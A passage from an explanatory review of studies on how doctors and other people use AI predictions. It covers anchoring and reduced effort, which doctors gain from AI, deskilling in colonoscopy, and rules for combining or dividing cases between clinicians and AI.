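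The radiologists did not seem to work less overall, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The loss appeared among all but the most skilled radiologists. It also appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, so hiding the AI's predictions only in ambiguous cases would probably not prevent it.

Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that the AI made history less useful. The two papers may use the same data, though the abstract of *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* does not name its data set. Their design is the same, and other researchers have reused the data on the 227 radiologists, for example in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026).

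Both findings could be right. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the AI reduced the benefit of history by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval includes reductions of up to about 1.1 points, more than the full 0.9-point benefit of history. Their estimate is also an average over all patients, including some whose notes were nearly empty. If history mattered for one patient in ten and the AI reduced its benefit by three points for those patients, the average benefit would fall by only 0.3 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

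Reading times would not reveal the problem either, because a radiologist can spend time reading the patient's history and still base the decision on the AI's prediction. In the 227-radiologist experiment, having the history added about eight seconds per patient without the AI and about seven with it, a difference well within chance.

Before relying on the reversal, readers need to know whether the researchers used the same readings to identify the cases where history was most valuable and to show its benefit without AI. If so, regression to the mean could make that benefit appear to shrink with AI. This would explain a weaker pattern, but not by itself a reversed one.

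### Less effort when the AI is confident

The most detailed evidence about effort comes from outside medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and in September another 2,000 judged 40 each. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities and told participants they had done so.

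In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%. Some of the statements the AI was certain about may have been easier to judge. The second stage accounts for this by having participants judge some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The table shows the difference that seeing the probability made. "Own information" is what people knew apart from the AI's answer, and its accuracy is an estimate based partly on how much they searched. Standard errors are in brackets.

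| AI's probability that the statement was true | Change in time | Change in accuracy of people's own information, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds (1.7) | −2.7 (1.3) |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds (0.8) | +0.2 (0.4) |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds (0.8) | −0.3 (0.4) |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds (0.6) | −0.1 (0.2) |

Overall, people spent about 8% less time when they saw the AI's probability. They saved most of that time where the AI was confident, which is sensible if its probabilities are reliable. When a calibrated AI gives 95%, it is wrong on only 5 statements in 100, so even a perfect search could correct at most 5 answers, compared with 50 when the AI gives 50%.

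The lost effort did little harm here, except when the AI was confident that a statement was false. It can do more harm elsewhere. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with a less precise one.

People who searched less did not simply defer to the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have got more statements right by copying it. Either distrust of the AI or overconfidence could explain this, and the two can produce almost the same answer. In a simple example, true and false statements are equally common, a person's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI independently gives 75%. The table applies to this example the weights that researchers estimated for two groups with the log-odds model.

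| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own view | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 39% |

Both groups end up on the wrong side of 50%, the fact-checkers mainly because they exaggerate their own evidence and the radiologists mainly because they discount the AI's.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then estimated the effect of removing each mistake. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for perfect reasoning. Correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The researchers had not pre-registered this analysis, but a simpler result supports it. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true, and people who had looked nothing up were especially badly calibrated.

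Doctors may differ from amateurs. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. The difference may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the evidence that radiologists discounted the AI's predictions relative to their own judgement largely disappeared after correction for poor calibration.

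Stronger AI will probably reduce effort further, because it is confident more often. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search got 86.4% of a sample of these statements right, compared with 73.3% for the GPT-4o used in the experiment, and it was uncertain about far fewer of them. A larger share of its mistakes would therefore come with a confident prediction, and people search least when the AI is confident.

### Making people think first

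Designers have tried to make people think before they accept AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs in a non-medical experiment with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

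The closest evidence on doctors comes from experiments in which they commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the results conflict. Physicians who thought aloud became better at telling right advice from wrong when they diagnosed first, but veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first hardly used the advice.

In the 227-radiologist experiment, 35 radiologists read every X-ray without AI before reading it again with AI. The predictions raised their average error by about 0.2 points, the same as for radiologists who never read a patient's X-ray twice, so judging every case alone first did not make the AI more useful to them. However, this was a weak form of forced reflection, because the radiologists read a whole batch of other patients' X-rays between the two readings, and nobody asked them to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the AI.

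Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. This is a breast radiologist's opinion, not a trial result, but it fits the problem that Taib and colleagues found. Readers who have already marked a cancer will notice if the AI has not, while those who start from the AI's unmarked image have no reading of their own to compare it with. Pesapane also advises doctors to write a line whenever they overrule the AI or change their reading because of it, so that after a year they know where it fails in their department.

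The best time to show the advice may also vary by case. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that the team that ran the 2025 eye-tracking study is testing whether AI information should appear as soon as a radiologist opens a case or on request.

Thinking harder will not correct every mistake. A few physicians in the sepsis experiment wrote that the AI had made them reconsider a case, but reconsidering helps only if the doctor knows what to look for. The Danish physicians who double-counted a test result had a reminder of the overlap on every screen. More time would not have given them what they needed, which was a way to calculate how much the AI's answer added.

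### When is more effort worth the cost?

Agarwal and colleagues put the cost of involving a radiologist at about $10 per patient, roughly what they paid for each reading. They used the same figure with and without AI because the reading times were so similar, and *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* also uses one fixed cost whenever a radiologist takes part. A hospital that gives its radiologists an AI like this one saves none of their time. It pays about 36 cents more per patient for the extra six seconds, which is worthwhile only if the diagnoses improve. Savings would have to come from leaving the radiologist out of some cases, so the cost of a radiologist's time matters in deciding who should read which cases.

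Extra effort is worthwhile when the chance of preventing an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the time. If a doctor's time costs $3.60 a minute and a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, an extra minute per patient is worthwhile when it prevents at least one miss in about 280 patients. An extra minute can easily do this if the doctor might find something new, such as an unmarked cancer or a relevant line in the patient's history. It is less likely to do so if the doctor only spends longer looking at an uncertain number from the AI.

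Cases where the doctor and the AI disagree are a natural place to spend extra time. Suppose they each diagnose 100 patients separately and disagree about 20. An extra minute on each of those 20 costs $72. If the doctor corrects two wrong diagnoses in that time, each correction costs $36.

An extra minute on each of the other 80 patients costs $288, and it can help only where the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake. If a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, uncovering one such mistake still justifies the expense. But at many hospitals radiologists' time is scarcer than money, and in those 80 minutes a radiologist working at the experiment's average pace could read X-rays for about 29 more patients.

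## Which doctors gain, and does working with AI change their skill?

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but some became more accurate and others less accurate. If a hospital could predict which doctors would improve, it could give the AI only to them.

Yu and colleagues looked for such a predictor among 140 of the radiologists. They measured each radiologist's gain as the fall in average error, on a scale from 0 to 100, across 15 findings. To see how much a perfect predictor could achieve, they split the 136 radiologists who had completed a survey into two halves by their actual gains, adjusted for chance. Error fell by an average of 0.47 points in the half with larger gains and rose by an average of 0.36 points in the other half.

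A model using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not help predict which radiologists would gain more. Those predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09.

After guarding against regression to the mean, Yu and colleagues found that unaided skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained from AI either. The radiologists who did best without AI generally also did best with it.

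### Skill and calibration together

Martin reanalysed the same experiment and found that less accurate radiologists did gain more, once he accounted for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The table shows the difference in gain, in percentage points of accuracy, for a radiologist one standard deviation higher on each trait.

| Radiologists | Accuracy, ignoring calibration | Accuracy, for equal calibration | Calibration, for equal accuracy |
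|---|---|---|---|
| All 227 | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |
| 68 who read the same patients with and without AI | −0.24 (p = 0.113) | −0.57 (p = 0.003) | +0.52 (p = 0.013) |
| 140, probably those Yu and colleagues studied | Not reported | −0.43 (p = 0.195) | +0.34 (p = 0.246) |

Accuracy matters more in the third column because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. The figures for all 227 radiologists imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. Weak radiologists have more errors to correct but are often poor at judging when they are wrong, so the two effects partly cancel out.

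The two analyses do not really conflict. Looking at skill alone, both found that weaker radiologists gained slightly more, but neither could rule out chance. They also used different measures. Yu and colleagues measured how far a radiologist's probability was from the panel's, while Martin measured only whether both were on the same side of 50%. If a disease is present and a radiologist moves from 60% to 90%, the error on Yu's measure falls a lot, but accuracy on Martin's stays the same.

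Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their gain from AI on another. This keeps luck on individual patients from distorting the comparison, but a radiologist who was tired throughout the unaided readings would still look weak and then appear to benefit from AI.

Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI before deciding who should have it, but that would take many cases. In Martin's data, the gain had a standard deviation of about 9.4 points from one reading to another, so an estimate of a radiologist's average gain from 60 patients could be more than two points too high or too low. Estimating it to within one point would take roughly 340 patients, and the differences Martin found are smaller than one point.

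### Experience in colonoscopy

Experience may matter more in other specialties. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with an AI that marks polyps on the screen. The seven less experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and in 39.5% with it. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before and 26.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

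The experienced endoscopists did not gain, even though they started with a lower rate and had room to improve. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced endoscopists may have been less willing to use the AI's marks.

In a much larger study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities, however, AI raised detection whatever the endoscopist's skill (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). The Norwegian trial had only 13 endoscopists, so a few individuals could account for the difference between its groups.

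### Learning to diagnose with AI

A doctor who does well with AI may or may not be learning from it. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments testing this with medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital who had no experience diagnosing scans.

In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute training workshop on ten real cases. For practice, they judged whether growths on 30 chest CT scans were cancerous. Half the scans showed cancers confirmed by tissue samples, and the other half showed growths that had not changed significantly in three years. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 84, which had AI in training only, practice only, both or neither.

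| When students had AI | Accuracy in practice | Change in sensitivity compared with no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | – |
| Training only | 71% | −5 |
| Practice only | 75% | −9 |
| Both | 81% | +5 |

All three groups with AI became more accurate, but two of them missed more cancers and gained accuracy only because they raised far fewer false alarms. The group with AI in both phases seems to have missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though the five-point changes in sensitivity are borderline. The AI alone was right on 83% of the scans, so even the best group achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

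Training with AI also seems to have helped students rely on it more appropriately. When the AI was right, students who had trained with it disagreed with it 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who first saw it in practice. When it was wrong, both groups disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time, though it was wrong on only five scans.

The second experiment tested whether students did better after the AI was gone. It had 240 new students in three groups of 80, and all of them diagnosed the last 15 scans without AI.

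| Earlier use of AI | Accuracy on the last 15 scans, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Outlines and probabilities during training | 82% |
| Full AI output on the first 15 practice scans | 88% |

Students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans were ten points more accurate when they then read scans without it (95% confidence interval 6 to 14). The students who had seen only outlines and probabilities also improved, so they could learn from the AI's answers without an explanation. Because the unaided scans came straight after the aided ones, the experiment does not show how long the learning lasts. It also does not show how using the AI affects the skill of specialists, who have less to learn from an AI that is right 83% of the time.

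### Do doctors who use the same AI make the same mistakes?

If doctors all learned the same blind spots from an AI, a second opinion would be less useful. To test this, He and colleagues simulated committees of three students who had the same kind of AI support. Each committee took the majority answer, which gives the same result as asking a third doctor when two disagree. The researchers compared each committee's accuracy with the accuracy expected if its members made errors independently. The table shows the results of the first experiment.

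| When students had AI | One student | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Practice only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Without AI, a committee was only two points better than one student, because students tended to be wrong about the same scans. Training with AI did not change this, but using AI in practice raised the committee's advantage to eight points. The second experiment gave a similar but weaker result. On the last 15 scans, committees of students who had used AI on the first 15 scored three points below what they would have scored if their members' errors were independent. For students who had never used AI, the gap was five points.

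He and colleagues suggest that students who practise with AI each develop their own rules for using it. A simpler possible explanation is that the AI helped most with the scans that nearly everyone got wrong. Errors would then be less concentrated on a few hard scans, even if the students' habits were as similar as before. Real doctors also discuss cases, which these simulated committees could not.

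### Does unaided skill decline?

The opposite worry is deskilling, where doctors who rely on AI become worse without it. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of this in only one study of clinicians, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

The study followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021, and from then on the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on or off. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

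| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in about three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the same later period | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, trials that compare the same endoscopists' colonoscopies with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. In the later period, AI seemed to add 2.9 points, but detection with it was no higher than detection before AI was introduced.

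But the last row is also evidence that deskilling isn't the whole explanation. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working without AI, their results with it should have been better than their old results. Either they had become less careful both with and without AI, or something else had lowered detection generally.

Other changes at the centres could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani argues that heavier workloads could have tired the endoscopists. This is possible, though some of the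 extra colonoscopies presumably replaced screening work that the study did not count.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. A changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists might spend less time scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this does harm only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The study did not measure where the endoscopists directed their attention, so this explanation is as speculative as the one it replaces. In their published reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called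 for trials.

Later evidence is more reassuring. In the Norwegian trial, experienced endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The confidence interval still includes a fall to about 23%, slightly smaller than the six-point fall in Poland. The less experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after they stopped using AI as before they started. These odds were adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. This group showed no clear sign of losing skill or learning anything lasting.

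Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. But detection rates may not capture the skill that matters most. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones.

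### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

All three colonoscopy studies share the problem that doctors' results change over time for reasons other than AI, including practice, new patients and busier clinics. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sets out which comparisons would separate these causes. In the hypothetical example below, all doctors start at 70% accuracy without AI, and those who receive it at once immediately reach 76%. The table shows the doctors' accuracy six months later.

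| Doctors' use of AI | Accuracy after six months |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 74% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Used it throughout | 77% |
| Used it until now, then lost it | 71% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, and each is a difference between two of these rows:

- The global effect compares doctors who have always used AI with doctors who never have. Here it is +3 points (77 − 74).
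- The immediate effect is what AI does for a doctor who has never used it before, +6 points (80 − 74).
- The habituation effect is what repeated use does to a doctor's performance with AI, −3 points (77 − 80).
- The skilling effect is what past use does to a doctor's performance without AI, −3 points (71 − 74).

The doctors who lost the AI went from 70% to 71% accuracy, but six months of ordinary practice without AI should have taken them to 74%. Using AI therefore left them three points worse off, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a slight improvement. If harder cases had lowered everyone's accuracy, the same comparison would show a decline even if AI had not reduced the doctors' skill.

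Changes in the benefit of AI are just as easy to misread. In the example, the benefit falls from six points to three, and habituation accounts for the whole drop because new users still gain six. If new users gained only four by then, habituation would account for one of the three lost points, and the other two would come from something that had changed for everybody, such as the mix of patients.

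Switching AI on and off for the same doctors does not solve the problem, because their unaided cases come after aided ones. If past use affected these doctors as much as it affected those in the table, a trial would show a benefit of six points (77% versus 71%), twice the global effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning doctors to use AI throughout, never use it, or start or stop using it at different times. This design provides every comparison in the table but needs more doctors than a simple trial. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, in medicine and elsewhere, and found that only 51 took repeated exposure into account.

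By this standard, the second experiment with students provides the best evidence on skill, because it compared how students who had used AI and students who never had read the same scans unaided. It found a gain of ten points, but over a single set of cases. The Polish and Norwegian studies lasted much longer and involved practising doctors, but neither had a group that never used AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. These records could show a decline in unaided skill. To find out whether AI had caused it, a hospital would also need results from similar doctors who had never used AI, and such doctors will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt it.

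## Is it better to combine separate answers or to divide the cases?

In most of the experiments so far, doctors saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Much of the possible gain was lost because doctors rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or counted the same evidence twice. A hospital can avoid having doctors weigh the AI's output by collecting separate answers from a doctor and an AI and combining them by a fixed rule, or by dividing the cases between them (delegation).

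### Breaking ties with a second doctor

Berger and colleagues propose a rule for yes-or-no questions called the hybrid confirmation tree. A doctor and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case, also without AI advice, and that judgement is final.

Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and all their errors are unrelated. Of 100 patients, the first doctor and the AI are both right about 56 and both wrong about 6. They disagree about the other 38. The second doctor gets 70% of those right, or 26.6, which brings the total to 82.6, so the tree beats both the AI and the doctors. A single doctor given this AI's advice would reach only about 75% if they responded to it as people typically did in the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

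If *h* is the doctors' accuracy and *a* is the AI's, the general formula simplifies to:

accuracy of the tree = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both doctors oppose it. In the example, they correctly overrule the AI for 9.8 patients in 100 and wrongly for 7.2, so the tree is 2.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. A better AI leaves fewer errors for the doctors to correct and more right answers for them to overturn. At an AI accuracy of about 84.5%, the two effects cancel out, and above that the tree is less accurate than the AI alone. This threshold rises with the doctors' accuracy and would be about 94% if they were right in 80% of cases.

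The tree needs 1.38 doctors per patient on average, because 38% of cases require a tiebreak. A majority vote of three doctors, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would need 2.42 doctors per patient and reach just 78.4%.

### When doctors share mistakes

Doctors tend to find the same cases hard, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are unrelated. Suppose the two doctors are wrong about the same 14 patients in 100 instead of 9, and right about the same 54 instead of 49. Each doctor is still right 70% of the time, but the tree's accuracy falls to 79.6%, just below the AI's.

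In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on six real data sets, two on skin cancer and the others on deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The rule was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more closely correlated with one another's than with the AI's, so a second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

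A hospital can still adjust the tree by moving the AI's threshold. If the AI flags every patient, the tree clears a patient only when both doctors do. If the AI flags nobody, the tree reports disease only when both doctors find it. Thresholds between these extremes give a range of compromises between missed disease and false alarms, a range that a vote among doctors does not offer.

### The tree against AI advice

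To compare the tree with AI advice, Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 existing judgements. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They then compared the accuracy of the combined answers with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree did better in all ten data sets, by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows the four medical ones.

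| Medical data set | Tree's advantage over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases that needed a second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

Two of these four advantages could be due to chance, and the simple average of all four is 2.8 points. The overall figure is higher because it appears to weight every case equally, and more than half of the cases came from an experiment in which laypeople predicted rearrest. The tree's advantage in that experiment was 5.8 points.

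The tree did better because tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was correct, they sided with it 71% of the time, while people given advice switched to it only 34% of the time. But tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given advice.

The first effect matters more when the AI is usually right, as it was in these disputes. At these rates, the tree would give the correct answer in about 21 of every 34 disputes, as many as the AI alone and three or four more than people with advice. On average, the tree therefore made up for people's poor use of advice but added little beyond the AI's own accuracy.

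A rule that lets more AI errors through could be dangerous if those errors were missed cancers. The results are somewhat reassuring, because in all ten data sets the tree detected more of the positive cases than people with advice did. It correctly ruled out more of the negative cases in only five.

Explanations did not remove the tree's advantage over AI advice. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of advice with explanations, and the tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three were from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Because they were barely better than chance, they could add little as tiebreakers.

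### What the second doctor costs

The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because it can include a second doctor's reading while the advised doctor works alone. In the four medical data sets, each additional correct diagnosis required between 7 and 22 additional readings, or about $70 to $220 at $10 a reading. That would be cheap for catching a melanoma that would otherwise be missed, but expensive for correctly identifying a harmless polyp. Berger and colleagues did not run a fairer test in which the advised doctor also gets a second opinion on disputed cases.

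The choice of second doctor makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers by their accuracy without AI. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for other high performers, but with a low performer as tiebreaker, it did slightly worse than AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgement and keep senior specialists for disputes.

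The tree was simulated, and no doctor in these data sets worked in one, so the results cannot show how it would change doctors' behaviour. In a hospital, the second doctor would know that every case had already caused a disagreement, and might judge it differently as a result. The first doctor might take less care, knowing that somebody else would settle disputes. The tree also requires a yes-or-no question, because with many possible diseases the second doctor might name a third disease instead of settling the disagreement.

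### Pooling more opinions

For open-ended diagnosis, a rule can pool ranked lists instead. A simple version gives one point to the first diagnosis on each list and half a point to the second. If a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, and a language model lists heart failure and then the same clot, all three diagnoses get one point. A third list that includes the clot could put it ahead, even though neither the physician nor the model ranked it first.

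In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted form of pooling on 2,133 written cases. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

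This is stronger evidence of complementarity than the tree provides, because the mixed groups also beat groups of models alone. But unlike the tree, this method needs past cases with known diagnoses to set the weights. The models were also of GPT-4's generation. Stronger models would leave physicians fewer errors to correct, so the best weights might give physicians' answers very little influence.

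Pooling can also work after doctors have seen the AI's advice. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists from the United States and Europe looked for prostate cancer on 75 patients' MRI scans, with biopsy results as the reference standard. The radiologists first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer.

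| Who made the diagnosis | Share of patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| One radiologist alone, on average | 63.2% |
| One radiologist with AI, on average | 66.2% |
| AI alone | 69.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight radiologists with AI | 73.3% |

A single radiologist with AI did better than one without it but worse than the AI alone, mainly because the radiologists rejected too much correct advice. Voting may have helped because they rejected it on different patients, so one radiologist's mistake did not decide the result.

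The vote beat the AI by three patients out of 75, which could easily be chance. Eight radiologists per patient is also far more than any hospital could afford. And because all eight had seen the same prediction, a convincing AI error could have swayed several votes at once. Counting the radiologists' first, independent answers instead would avoid this.

The same study also tested whether telling radiologists how accurate they and the AI were would help. At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw figures for their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI's help. They then diagnosed 100 patients, half of them new, with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They followed the AI more often than before, but were right in 69.6% of cases, compared with 76.0% for the AI. The feedback did not make the radiologists as accurate as the AI, which strengthens the case for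 letting a rule combine the answers.

### Dividing the cases

Delegation avoids the problem of combining answers by choosing one source for each patient. Agarwal and colleagues used the data on 227 radiologists to work out which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI. Their policy makes this choice from the AI's probability, and it minimises:

*m* × decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

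The decision loss counts wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up, with a missed finding counting as 1 and a false alarm as about one half. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ratio by comparing the probabilities radiologists gave with the treatment they recommended. At that ratio, a typical radiologist would act on any probability above about one in three. The price *m* is the dollar cost of a missed finding. Nobody knows this cost, so the researchers tried a wide range of values. The radiologist's time costs $10 per patient whenever one is involved and nothing when the AI decides alone.

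The invented figures below show how the policy works. They give the decision loss per 100 patients, measured in missed findings.

| AI's probability | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Middling | 20 | 14 | 16 |

When the AI's probability is very low, the AI alone is both the most accurate and the cheapest. When the probability is middling, a radiologist working alone prevents the equivalent of six missed findings per 100 patients and costs $1,000 in time, so the radiologist is worth paying for if a missed finding costs more than about $167. A radiologist with AI is not the best choice in either case.

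The experiment produced the same ordering. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its predictions. The predictions also saved no time, so giving them to radiologists never reduced labour costs.

For airspace opacity, the finding Agarwal and colleagues discuss in most detail, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding has a very high cost, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate policy reduced the decision loss and saved $4.90 of the $10 spent on each patient.

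These shares depend on the mistakes radiologists make with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases a perfect reasoner would reach the same decision and there would be no point in paying a radiologist. Training doctors to use predictions properly would therefore change the best division of labour. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and to show people its prediction in the rest.

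The analysis treats each finding separately, which probably exaggerates the savings. If the AI can safely rule out airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists who received only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain might also start to expect disease more often, and read differently from those in the experiment. The result also depends on the reference standard. The AI did less well when judged against other participants' opinions, and a policy based on those opinions would probably send more cases to radiologists.

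### Choosing case by case

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, another analysis of the same experiment, gave assisted radiologists a larger role, at least when it did not count their time as a cost. It used readings by 159 of the radiologists, excluding readings made with clinical history. The researchers trained a program on 259 X-rays to predict how well each of the three options would do on a given image, then tested its choices on 65 other X-rays. Unlike the policy of Agarwal and colleagues, this program could use the image itself as well as the AI's probability.

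The threshold for involving a radiologist can be changed without retraining the program, depending on how valuable the radiologist's time is. The table gives this threshold in points of error on the 100-point probability scale. At a threshold of 2, for instance, the program involves a radiologist only if it predicts that this will bring the answer at least two points closer to the panel's verdict.

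| Price of a radiologist | Finding | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| 2 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| 2 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Airspace opacity | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Both findings | 130 | 0 | 0 |

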